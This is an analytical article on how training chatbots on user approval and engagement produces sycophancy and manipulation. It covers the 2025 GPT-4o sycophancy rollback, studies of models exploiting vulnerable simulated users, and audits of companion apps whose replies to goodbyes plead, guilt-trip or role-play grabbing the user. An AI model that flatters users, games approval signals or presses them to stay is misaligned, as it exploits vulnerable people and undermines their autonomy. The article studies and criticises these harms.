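The simulated gambler already wants permission to gamble when the conversation starts. The chatbot gives it and gets a higher rating. The rater's instructions fix what the user wants, and nothing the chatbot says can alter them, so this is not an induced preference shift. For this reason, the researchers describe their models as exploiting flaws in users' feedback, and reserve the word "tampering" for deeper and more lasting influence, such as changing a person's values.

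The advice setting comes closer to changing what users want. A user who is unsure about smoking may try it because of what the chatbot said. The simulation then presents this as a good experience, which can raise the user's next rating. Training therefore rewards the chatbot for influencing the user's decision and mood, but still not for any lasting change in taste. Weekly encouragement of this kind might well change a real person's tastes, but a conversation of one or two turns is too short to show that. The researchers also tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase much compared with shorter conversations.

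### Would real users reward this?

The study's main weakness is that no real person rated anything. In the simulations, the booking tool always failed, and harmful choices in the advice setting always turned out to be enjoyable. Williams and colleagues reply that their results require only a small minority of users to give feedback like the simulated users'. They also cite a study from the same period in which training on human ratings taught models to convince real raters of wrong answers. The 2% result supports their reply, but the model must also be able to recognise the minority, whose feedback must be fairly consistent. A vulnerable person who sometimes rewards honesty, or who seldom rates anything, provides a much weaker training signal.

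*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence from real users. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, looking for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, replace their value judgments or lead them to act against their values. The most common kind of severe case appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. About one in 300 conversations showed signs of a severely vulnerable user. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm got a thumbs-up more often than average. People who rate conversations may be unusual, and the study measured the potential for harm more than harm itself. But it suggests that some real users approve of replies that may be bad for them, and that a model trained only on approval would learn from their ratings.

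Companies do train on such signals. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe Meta's development of social chatbots for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation within ten minutes, and used the predictions to help select replies for further training. They relied mainly on trained annotators' preferences, because users' signals were noisy. Of eight versions tested on users after launch, seven increased engagement. The other had been optimized too heavily against the reward model, so its reward scores rose sharply while engagement fell slightly. Developers can detect that failure in average engagement, but the average would still look good if a model gamed feedback from only a small minority of users. OpenAI's 2025 GPT-4o update, which flattered users, was conspicuous because it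 affected so many of them.

### Other models, other methods

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) adapted the therapy, advice and politics settings and trained 11 models in them, ranging from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half the users were gameable, and the researchers measured exploitation as how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the others. In therapy, larger models tended to exploit gameable users less, with a rank correlation of −0.84 between size and exploitation (−1 would mean that every larger model exploited them less). In advice and politics, larger models tended to exploit them more, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.72.

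The therapy instructions gave the chatbot the role of a therapist and described gameable users as easily influenced. In the advice setting, the model had to infer who was easily influenced from how eagerly users sought approval in their messages. When the researchers added the therapist role to the advice setting, larger models no longer did worse than smaller ones. They conclude that larger models respond better to explicit warnings but are also better at detecting and exploiting subtle signs of vulnerability.

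The training method may matter too. Williams and colleagues used KTO and picked the ten best conversations out of 160, so one unusual harmful reply could enter the training data. Eshuijs and colleagues used a method that compares five replies to the same message. This mostly reinforces what a model already tends to say, so earlier safety training is more likely to last. Two models without safety training exploited therapy users about as much as the smallest chatbots did, while models of the same size with safety training showed little or no exploitation. A model's behaviour before training and its scores on most safety benchmarks were poor predictors of what it would learn, although sycophancy scores predicted exploitation well in the advice setting.

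All 11 models date from 2023 or 2024. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), covers newer models but studies prompting instead of training. The researchers gave 15 models a hidden sales goal and had simulated customers mention a difficulty. In one case, an airline customer who was short of money asked whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The model recommended the refund all 20 times when it had no goal, but when it was given one, it cited the customer's lack of money as a reason to take the voucher. Twelve of the 15 models used customers' distress or financial strain in this way. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol pushed the goal in at most 2.1% of replies under any instruction.

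Targeting can therefore arise without training on approval, and at least one recent model largely resists this way of producing it. The study does not show whether that model would also resist feedback training. Detectors trained for the task could help somewhat with the problem of unreliable judges. They recognised exploitative sales pressure with 79% accuracy, while general-purpose language models used as judges averaged 62% at best. The detectors did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data, and a developer may not know in advance which kinds to include.

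## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered people. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The company published two accounts of what went wrong, which describe in a real product what the experiments with simulated users had shown on a small scale.

### What OpenAI released

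OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company wanted to make the model's default personality feel more intuitive and effective. Its second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company builds an update. Engineers test many small changes separately, combine the promising ones and evaluate the result. This time the changes included fresher data, better use of memory (what ChatGPT retains from earlier conversations) and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

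OpenAI added the new signal to reinforcement learning that already rewarded answers for being correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's published rules. The weight on each signal shapes how the model behaves.

*Sam Altman's Sprint to Correct OpenAI's Direction and Fend Off Google*, in *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o on users' choices between pairs of answers, which ChatGPT showed them millions of times a day. Early versions that relied heavily on such signals did little better on internal tests of science and reasoning, so users' liking for the model was already a poor guide to its abilities.

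The release began on April 24 and finished the next day. Besides flattering people, the new model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the model replied that the idea had potential.

### How a small weight can win

OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". Neither account gives the weights, but an invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose that training compares two replies to someone with a bad business plan:

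| | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Primary signal | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| User approval | 0.60 | 0.90 |

If approval has weight $w$ and the primary signal has the rest, the flattering reply scores higher when

$$0.30\,w > 0.04\,(1-w)$$

which is true for any $w$ above about 12%. Approval can win with such a small weight because the primary signal hardly distinguishes between the replies. That seems plausible if the signal mostly measures things like accuracy, since a flattering reply can get its facts right.

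A small increase in the weight can produce a disproportionate increase in flattery. At 10%, the candid reply scores higher and training favours it, but at 15% the flattering reply scores higher, and each round of training makes replies like it more common. Developers often limit this drift by penalising a model for moving too far from where it started, but the score itself wouldn't stop the drift at 15% flattery.

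The example also shows how changes that pass their tests individually can fail in combination. Suppose two changes each put 7% of the weight on something that favours flattery as much as approval does. The candid reply still scores higher with either change alone, but the flattering reply scores higher with both, because the weight is then 14%. OpenAI similarly said in its early assessment that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that several may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination.

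### Why the tests missed it

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on launches measured sycophancy. The company also ran A/B tests, and the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it.

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes those tests in more detail, drawing on *New York Times* interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI tried several candidate versions on users. People preferred the answers from one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. These tests were an outer loop of selection that could favour whatever brings people back the next day, even though a thumbs-up rewards only a single reply.

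Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model "felt" slightly off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it was too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. OpenAI released it anyway because of the A/B results, and later said this was the wrong call.

Complaints began at once. Late on Sunday, April 27, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began to restore an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. But the restored version, from late March, was also sycophantic. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included the March one, had made the model too flattering. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept the March version because going back further would have lost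 improvements in maths, science and coding.

### Approval as a proxy for help

OpenAI wanted helpful answers and used approval as a proxy for them, whereas a video service that trains its recommender on watch time usually wants more watch time. OpenAI's published rules already told the assistant to help users, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time", as Fortune pointed out that week. The update therefore failed by OpenAI's own standard, and the company reversed it when it learned of the effect, which suggests that flattery was not the aim. But OpenAI chose the proxy, and whether users came back daily was a business measure as well as a sign of usefulness, so the lack of a plan to flatter does not settle who is responsible.

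The two accounts also don't show that the update changed what anyone wanted. It was fully deployed for only a few days, and people may have rewarded praise because they already liked it. Evidence that flattery changes people comes from experiments with other models.

### A conversation about a quarrel

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, first measured how common flattery is. They collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had decided that every one of these posters was in the wrong, but eleven leading models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

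The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in one of these disputes, read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions, and wrote a message to the other person. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it for eight rounds with a model that either took their side or did not.

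In the live chats, people who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale. They were also half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they trusted the model more, rated its answers more highly and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. Training a model on ratings or return visits would therefore reward the replies that made people less willing to repair their relationships.

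Telling people that a reply came from AI did not seem to protect them from its influence. In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, those who were told it was from AI trusted the reply less than those who were told it was from a person, but it influenced both groups equally. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective" or "fair", which suggests that many did not notice the flattery, and this matters for an effect test that includes covertness.

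The main limitation is that Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral condition. The difference between the two conditions could come from flattery making people stubborn, criticism making them more conciliatory, or both. They had considered neutral replies but found that people often read them as approval.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did include a neutral model, which they made by having a second pass remove validating language from its answers. In one of their experiments, 1,099 people discussed a conflict with a sycophantic or neutral model. After one conversation, those who used the sycophantic model did not blame the other person more and were no worse at seeing that person's side. Cheng and colleagues' result concerns willingness to apologise, which is a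 different measure, so both results can be right. But criticism may account for some of the difference they found.

### Three or four weeks of use

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial with 1,364 American adults. Some had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and a control group had none. The researchers chose topics where the user was considering something unwise, such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship, because flattery could do the most damage there.

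People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral group. This difference may only show that people liked one product better than another. Someone who is given a better coffee machine will go to cafes less, without any change in their taste for coffee.

Another result is harder to explain that way. The sycophantic group was slightly less satisfied with its real-world social interactions, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. Their friends had presumably not changed, so the assistant may have changed what participants expected of them. However, participants did not spend less time with others, and the assistant had no significant effect on their intellectual humility or on how well understood they felt by other people. The effect on satisfaction was also small,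 and the researchers had preregistered satisfaction as an exploratory measure.

The clearest evidence of a change in what people want comes from a four-week trial of something close to flattery. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues had 2,028 British adults talk to a model for five to ten minutes every weekday. They varied how strongly the model acted to build a relationship with the user, for example by expressing emotions or showing interest in them. They controlled the strength precisely by adding or subtracting a pattern in the model's internal activity.

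Before and after the month, participants rated how much they wanted AI companionship in future. Those who had talked to relationship-seeking versions ended up 5.8 points higher on a 100-point scale than those who had talked to colder ones, after adjusting for their starting points. In a parallel trial with only one conversation per person, the researchers found no such effect a month later. The month-long trial is a better test of an induced preference shift than the field experiments on feeds, because it was randomised and measured a desire at the start and end. It does not show how long the desire lasted afterwards.

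People wanted more of the experience while enjoying it less. In the first session, they rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. They never found the warmer versions more helpful. Kirk and colleagues conclude that ratings of single conversations, which developers typically use in training, overestimate how much people will like such behaviour in the long run.

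Moderate warmth, rather than extreme warmth, was also the most engaging and produced the most attachment and the greatest desire for future companionship. If flattery works the same way, the April update was easy to notice because it went too far. A milder version might have pleased more people, changed them more and drawn fewer complaints.

### What OpenAI says it trains for

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The four-week trial suggests this could help if it means asking people how they feel after a month. It could make things worse if the company measures satisfaction by whether people return, since HH did well on that measure.

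OpenAI also promised to let users choose between personalities. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try three unlabelled versions of an assistant, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who did tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Letting users choose respects what they want at the time, but it would not have prevented the changes in the longer trials.

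OpenAI's next major model, GPT-5, was less validating. The company cut off access to GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, and Platformer reported a large backlash from users. Some felt they had lost a friend. Their complaints don't show whether GPT-4o had changed what they wanted from an assistant or had suited them from the start.

That October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and circulated a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman called for "better use of user signals", according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarised in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*. Even if a company doesn't train its model on a growth target, the target still affects which versions it releases. An OpenAI spokesperson told the *Times* that the company looks at return visits because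 they show that ChatGPT is "useful enough to come back to".

OpenAI's public rules are stricter. The *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, rules out using them to manipulate people or undermine human autonomy. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a further commitment to optimise answers for the user's benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This still allows training for time that benefits users, so someone has to decide which time does. The researchers behind Meta's social chatbots, by contrast, openly used engagement to judge new versions.

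A commitment about what to optimise would probably not have stopped the April update, because OpenAI already intended its model not to flatter. OpenAI acknowledges that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with its rules, and says it treats such cases as serious bugs. More practically, it promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good. The sycophancy tests would probably have caught the April update. But they examine the model's answers, so they could miss the changes in people that Ibrahim and colleagues and Kirk and colleagues measured, which took weeks of conversation to appear.

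## Companion apps that press users to stay when they say goodbye

Some companion apps press users to stay by answering a goodbye with a plea, a teasing hint or a pointed question. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found such replies to 37% of goodbyes on five popular apps. It also showed in experiments that replies like these keep people talking.

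A goodbye is useful to an app because it comes before the user leaves. Someone watching videos just closes the app, but people often tell a chatbot they are going. De Freitas and colleagues searched three sets of conversations for 60 expressions such as "gtg" and "ttyl". They found at least one in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, 11.5% of those with Flourish, a wellness app, and 11.8% of those from an earlier experiment with a companion built on GPT-4. Among some of the longest conversations, the share passed 50%, perhaps partly because longer conversations offer more chances for a match.

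In the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025), De Freitas describes a goodbye as a commercial temptation for apps that earn money from engagement, because the user has volunteered that they are about to leave and the app has one more chance to delay them.

The people who say goodbye may be the most attached. At the end of the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model they had been using, and 44% did. They scored 65.6 out of 100 on a measure of sadness when conversations end, compared with 35.9 for those who left without saying goodbye. If users of companion apps are similar, pressing them to stay when they say goodbye mainly affects those who find it hardest to leave.

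### An audit of 1,200 goodbyes

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user. It exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a ready-made farewell, such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each of six apps, using a fresh profile or conversation each time so that nothing carried over. Two people sorted the replies by hand, agreeing almost every time, and identified six tactics.

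| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the user is leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% |
| Claiming to be hurt or abandoned | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% |
| Pressing for an answer | "Why? Are you going somewhere?" | 20% |
| Fear of missing out | "By the way I took a selfie today … Do you want to see it?" | 16% |
| Physical or coercive restraint | The character grabs the user's arm and says "No, you're not going" | 13% |
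| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on with the previous topic | 3% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

The apps differed widely. The table also lists two features that matter for explaining the differences.

| App | Manipulative replies | Companions on offer | Adverts at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59.0% | Many characters | Yes |
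| Talkie | 57.0% | Many characters | Yes |
| Replika | 31.0% | One companion | No |
| Character.ai | 26.5% | Many characters | No |
| Chai | 13.5% | Many characters | Yes |
| Flourish | 0% | One wellness companion | No |

The average for the first five is 37.4%, and including Flourish would lower it to 31%. An early version of the paper gave 43%. Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and the researchers included it because they expected it to behave differently. If Flourish's true rate were above about 1.5%, 200 attempts would probably have produced at least one manipulative reply.

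The headline figure covers very different messages. The most common tactic was a reply like "You're leaving already?", which many friends would say kindly. Excluding every reply that used it, about a quarter of goodbyes on the five apps still drew one of the other tactics. Restraint, the most extreme, followed about one goodbye in 20. These replies came after only four exchanges, so a long relationship cannot explain them. Real users, who may have talked to the same companion for months, could get more pressure or less.

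### What the replies do to people

To measure the effect of these messages, De Freitas and colleagues ran three experiments with more than 3,300 US adults in total. In the main one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion the researchers had built on GPT-4, then sent one of three goodbye messages. Jessie replied with either a friendly farewell or one of five tactics from the audit (all but ignoring the goodbye). Participants could then press a button to end the conversation at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. The researchers paid them slightly more for staying longer but didn't tell them this beforehand.

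In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange with a fictional app that ended in either one of the same tactics or a neutral reply, then rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The table combines both sets of results.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds stayed | Further messages sent | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly or neutral farewell | 16 | 0.23 | 46 |
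| Fear of missing out | 98 | 3.60 | 43 |
| Restraint | 63 | 1.59 | 74 |
| Pressing for an answer | 55 | 1.46 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon | 43 | 0.98 | 48 |
| Claiming to be hurt | 42 | 0.93 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people longer than the friendly farewell did. The most effective line was "Oh, okay. But before you go, I want to say one more thing." In the paper's main result, people who got this line sent up to 14 times more messages after saying goodbye and stayed about 80 seconds longer. The multiple is so large because people who got a friendly farewell sent hardly any messages.

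The friendly farewell also contained no question or request. The experiment had no condition in which Jessie asked an ordinary question, such as whether the user had plans for the evening, so some of the effect may come simply from giving the user something to answer.

Participants rated how they felt when they read the reply. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out line. For all five tactics, angrier participants sent more messages and wrote more words but did not stay longer, which fits a quick retort better than a longer chat. Neither guilt nor enjoyment explained why people stayed. A further experiment with 1,160 people compared the fear-of-missing-out line with a friendly farewell. The line raised curiosity by 15 to 18 points out of 100 but left enjoyment unchanged, and it worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15. The evidence about feelings is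 weaker than the evidence about behaviour, because the researchers randomised the messages but not the emotions, and curious participants also tended to enjoy themselves more.

The researchers also read 250 of the conversations that continued. In 75% of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving. In 43%, the participant was polite. These included some participants whom Jessie had just "grabbed by the arm", one of whom offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". Others asked "Are you threatening me?" An app that measures engagement by counting messages would count both kinds of reply.

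Restraint and claims of hurt made people much more inclined to abandon the fictional app and to warn others about it. Agreement that the company deserved to be sued also rose, from 17 out of 100 to 37 for restraint and 31 for claims of hurt. The fear-of-missing-out line had no significant effect on any of these measures, although it delayed people most. Participants were reacting to a single written exchange, and real users who are attached to an app might be more forgiving.

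De Freitas told Karpas (2026), in *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI*, that people are not very good at detecting this kind of manipulation. That claim goes a little further than the experiment, in which readers rated all five tactics as more manipulative than a neutral reply. They seem to have noticed the manipulation without blaming the company for it. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), an announcement of a talk by De Freitas, adds a newer result that people who perceive an intention to manipulate them are less likely to stay in the conversation out of curiosity.

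The pattern matters for any company that keeps whichever version of its chatbot does best with users. If a version that role-plays grabbing users by the arm drives them away, retention tests might remove it but could leave the teasing version in place.

### Delaying an exit and changing a want

The messages changed what people did without much changing what they wanted, so this is not yet an induced preference shift. The experiments followed people for at most ten minutes after the goodbye, and most of those who kept writing still wanted to leave. A month of such messages might change preferences more, but nobody seems to have tested this.

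The nearest evidence comes from longer, broader studies of companionship. Kirk and colleagues found that models that acted to build a relationship left people about 6 points sadder, on a 100-point scale, when conversations ended. This sadness grew over the four weeks, mainly in the last, when participants were about to lose access. Over the month, 23% of participants came to want the model more while liking it less. They estimate that for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one, one more person developed this pattern. They found no benefit to emotional or social health from the warmer models. But the trial varied warmth throughout the conversation, so it did not test what pressure at the end would add.

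*The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) summarises another four-week randomised experiment, by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Emotional dependence varied with the topic of conversation and with whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start tended to become more dependent. Participants in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describe their own dependence. One was sad to be confiding in an AI because there seemed to be nobody else. Accounts like this cannot separate the effect of a companion from the effect of the loneliness that led someone to it, and De Freitas's earlier research found that companions can reduce loneliness.

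No independent group appears to have repeated the audit of goodbyes. In the closest study, *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had formed romantic relationships with AI companions when they were 18 to 25. Thirteen also shared material from their chat histories.

Some of these companions also resisted when users tried to leave them altogether, not just end a chat. One woman had decided to delete Replika after an exam, but she said the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". When she logged in again years later, her companion told her it had missed her. When another woman tried to leave a possessive character on Character.ai, it threatened to kill itself.

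General-purpose assistants that users had turned into partners also coaxed them. When one man said he was tired of studying, his ChatGPT companion said it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. A Grok companion kept asking for more after its user said he felt better. The study shows that this happens outside a laboratory, on several services, but not how common it is, because it covered only 16 volunteers, some of whom had already posted about their relationships.

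### Four explanations

Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to retain users, but their interviews show only what the companions did, not why. De Freitas and colleagues leave open where the behaviour comes from and whether the designers know how common it is. At least four explanations are plausible, and more than one could be true of the same app.

The behaviour may come from the company's system prompt, even if the prompt doesn't mention goodbyes. An instruction to be a devoted partner who misses the user could be enough. The experiment with Jessie, which was GPT-4 instructed to talk like a companion, gives this some support. The researchers planted one plea, and in at least one conversation Jessie added more, including "I fear being left alone again". A general-purpose model can therefore continue the pleading without any training by a companion company.

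Or the model may be imitating people. De Freitas says in the Harvard Gazette that a person "might say goodbye like 10 times before leaving", and the human writing that models are trained on contains many reluctant goodbyes. Novels probably contain more dramatic ones than ordinary life does. Imitation explains the mild "You're leaving already?" well, but it is less able to explain why one app pressed users four times as often as another, unless their models were trained on very different text.

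Role-play offers a better explanation of those differences. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the audit picked popular characters at random, and users write many of the characters on such apps. A character written as jealous would be expected to object when the user leaves. The character that threatened suicide was written by a user, who based it on a figure from a novel who has a mental illness. The woman who fell for the character did not know the book. Narrated actions such as grabbing an arm are also a convention of written role-play. But role-play does not explain all the differences, because Replika offers a single companion and still pressed users in 31% of cases, while Chai offers many characters and had the lowest rate of the five.

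Finally, the company may have trained or tuned its system on engagement, which favors replies that delay a user's exit. This could also happen without anyone thinking about goodbyes.

Flourish fits all four explanations. It differs from the other apps in its purpose and business model, and probably also in its instructions, conversational style and training. De Freitas and colleagues take the fact that it did not press users to stay as a sign that design intent influences behaviour. Flourish does show that a companion app can let users leave, but it differs from the others in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

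The pressure to stay may also result from neglect. According to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of how users experience the loss of a companion, current platforms treat these relationships as indefinite by default and don't deliberately plan for them to end. The paper is about losing a companion altogether, but a company that never planned for that may also have given its model no instructions for everyday goodbyes.

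### Rewarding a reply for getting an answer

Companies have published methods for making chatbots hold people's attention. Microsoft built XiaoIce, a social chatbot of the 2010s, to lengthen conversations, and used the number of turns in a conversation as a measure of success. Chai Research, which runs the Chai app, went on to score individual replies. Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, describe a system that worked like this:

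1. A language model fine-tuned on novels wrote four possible replies to the user's message. (Ordinary dialogue had made it bland.)
2. A second, smaller model scored each reply by how likely it was to be "engaging".
3. The app showed the user the reply with the highest score.

The scoring model learned from millions of real conversations, and nobody had to label them by hand. In a conversation with $N$ replies from the chatbot, the label for reply $i$ was

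$$y_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i \le N-K \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With $K=1$, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything afterwards, so only the last reply in each conversation counted as a failure.

Under this rule, "Good night, sleep well" gets a 0 however much the user liked it, because it is nearly always the last reply in a conversation. "Wait, before you go" gets a 1 whenever the user asks what it is, and "Please don't leave" gets a 1 even if the user writes back to say that they are leaving. A model trained on these labels is likely to score gracious farewells low, although nobody specified how it should score them.

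Choosing among several replies can then make a rare behaviour common. Suppose that the language model answers 10% of goodbyes with a plea or a hook, and that the scoring model always prefers those. The chance that at least one of four replies contains one is

$$1 - 0.9^4 \approx 34\%$$

and with 16 replies to choose from it would be 81%. The language model is the same throughout. Irvine and colleagues did not change its parameters, though they hoped to use the scores for further training later.

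A plea at goodbye can also increase engagement as soon as the user's next message, so even the most short-sighted scoring rule will reward it. In the hypothetical video service, a taste for pranks increases viewing over many evenings, so a myopic recommender gets no credit for building it.

Chai tested the method on its users. Conversations became up to 70% longer than without the scoring model. Choosing from 16 replies instead of four lengthened them by roughly another 14%, but the company kept to four because of the cost and the delay. It also compared three scoring models over 30 days, using separate groups of new users:

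| What the scoring model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user will write again | +24% | +12% |
| The user will not ask for a different reply | +4% | +25% |
| Both | +17% | +30% |

The model that made conversations longest did least to bring people back, which fits the later finding that some ways of delaying people also make them want to quit. A company that cares about retention therefore has a commercial reason to avoid the crudest pressure. Irvine and colleagues say companies will often want to optimise retention, but they use conversation length partly because retention is slow and expensive to test.

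A scoring model of this kind might learn to favour romantic messages as well as pleas to stay. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that real conversations continued more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. They also tended to last longer after the chatbot misrepresented its abilities or claimed to be sentient. This is a correlation, and people who are already absorbed may both flirt more and write more. A model that predicts whether the user will write again would still learn the correlation.

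XiaoIce and the 2023 Chai system are old, and Chai's language model was very small by 2026 standards. Nie and colleagues reported that Meta more recently used similar predictions to help select training replies for its social chatbots. The audit did not cover those chatbots, so it cannot show whether this selection leads them to press users to stay when they say goodbye.

Chai's case suggests that the link between optimising for engagement and manipulative farewells is not simple. The company had published a method that seems almost certain to penalise gracious farewells, yet two years later its app had the lowest rate of manipulative farewells among the five commercial apps. Chai may have changed its method, its users may rarely have rewarded pleas to stay, or its language model may rarely have produced them.

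### Telling the explanations apart

The four explanations predict different results, so experiments could separate them.

| Explanation | Result that would support it | Who could run the test |
|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The pressure mostly disappears when the same model runs without the company's instructions | The company |
| Imitation of human dialogue | A model trained only to predict text presses users about as often | Anyone, if the model is public |
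| Role-play characters | Possessive characters press users far more often than easy-going ones on the same app | Outsiders |
| Training on engagement | The rate rises as training goes on, or as the scoring model chooses from more replies | The company |

The role-play test would be the easiest. An outsider could create two characters with the same history on one app, make one jealous and the other relaxed, and send each 200 goodbyes. If both pressed the user to stay equally often, their personalities would be an unlikely cause. If only the jealous character did, engagement might still play a part, because companies choose which characters to show users. A ranking based on use would promote the characters that are hardest to leave, even if the company had never trained a model on engagement.

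Outsiders could also run a historical version of the engagement test, because Chai released models, code and anonymised conversations with its 2023 paper. They could give the old scoring model a goodbye with two possible replies, one gracious and one pleading, and compare the scores. This would show whether the method rewards pressure, but not whether any app uses such a method now.

Some cases probably have mixed causes. One woman in Chen and Hiniker's study had an AI boyfriend who would get angry and block her. She used up her free messages for the day winning him back, then had to pay for more. The company set the message limit, but the quarrels could have come from its instructions, the character or the romantic fiction in the model's training data. To tell whether the company wanted the quarrels, we would need to know whether it had noticed that they led users to buy messages.

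### What each test needs to know

The people who sorted the replies in the audit needed only the replies. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark for undesirable behaviour in assistants, automates this kind of check. It uses a language model to flag conversations in which the assistant used cliffhangers, guilt about the user's absence or similar hooks beyond what the user had asked for. Such checks work on any product without the company's help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that another benchmark, DarkBench, found manipulative patterns in about half of its conversations with 14 models.

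Under the effect criterion, an auditor can combine a check of this kind with the experiments, which show that these messages delay people who want to leave without adding to their enjoyment. The auditor reaches the same verdict whichever of the four explanations is right. People can still disagree about whether an 80-second delay does much harm, and about whether a plea as open as "I need you" can be manipulation at all. An auditor also has to consider what the user signed up for, since someone who pays for an affectionate companion may be glad to hear that it will miss them.

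The incentive criterion requires facts that are harder to get. All five commercial apps can earn more when people stay longer, but that is the company's incentive, and the criterion concerns the score used to shape the system. A company funded by adverts could still train its chatbot on something else. In the audit, the three apps with adverts had the two highest rates and the lowest of the five, which hints that little can be inferred from the business model. An auditor would need to know how the company labels its data, how far into the future the labels extend, and which live tests it uses to decide what to release. Examining the language model alone would not be enough, since in Chai's 2023 system the incentive was in the scoring model that chose between replies.

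An auditor applying the intent criterion to a company would need its instructions to the model, and internal messages showing whether anyone had asked for this behaviour or had noticed it and kept it. To apply the criterion to the chatbot, the auditor could change the circumstances and see whether the pleading adapts. A chatbot that aims to keep people talking should try something else if pleading makes a particular user leave sooner, while one that is only playing a jealous character might go on pleading. The audit could not capture this difference because it recorded only one reply to each goodbye.

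## Whether the trained system has an intention of its own

The hypothetical video service did not meet the intent criterion because the example stipulated that its recommender had no intent. The predictor in the two-target test did not meet it either, because two numbers are too few to store an aim. Both conclusions depend on the assumption that a system must store its intentions. But under some formal definitions, a recommender can intend to change its users without storing that goal.

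### Definitions from criminal law and causal models

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, adapts the criminal law's idea of direct intent. An algorithm directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

1. It could have acted otherwise.
2. It can observe or infer the result.
3. By its own estimate, its action can cause the result.
4. It aims at the result, or it had other options that were, by its own estimate, less likely to cause it.

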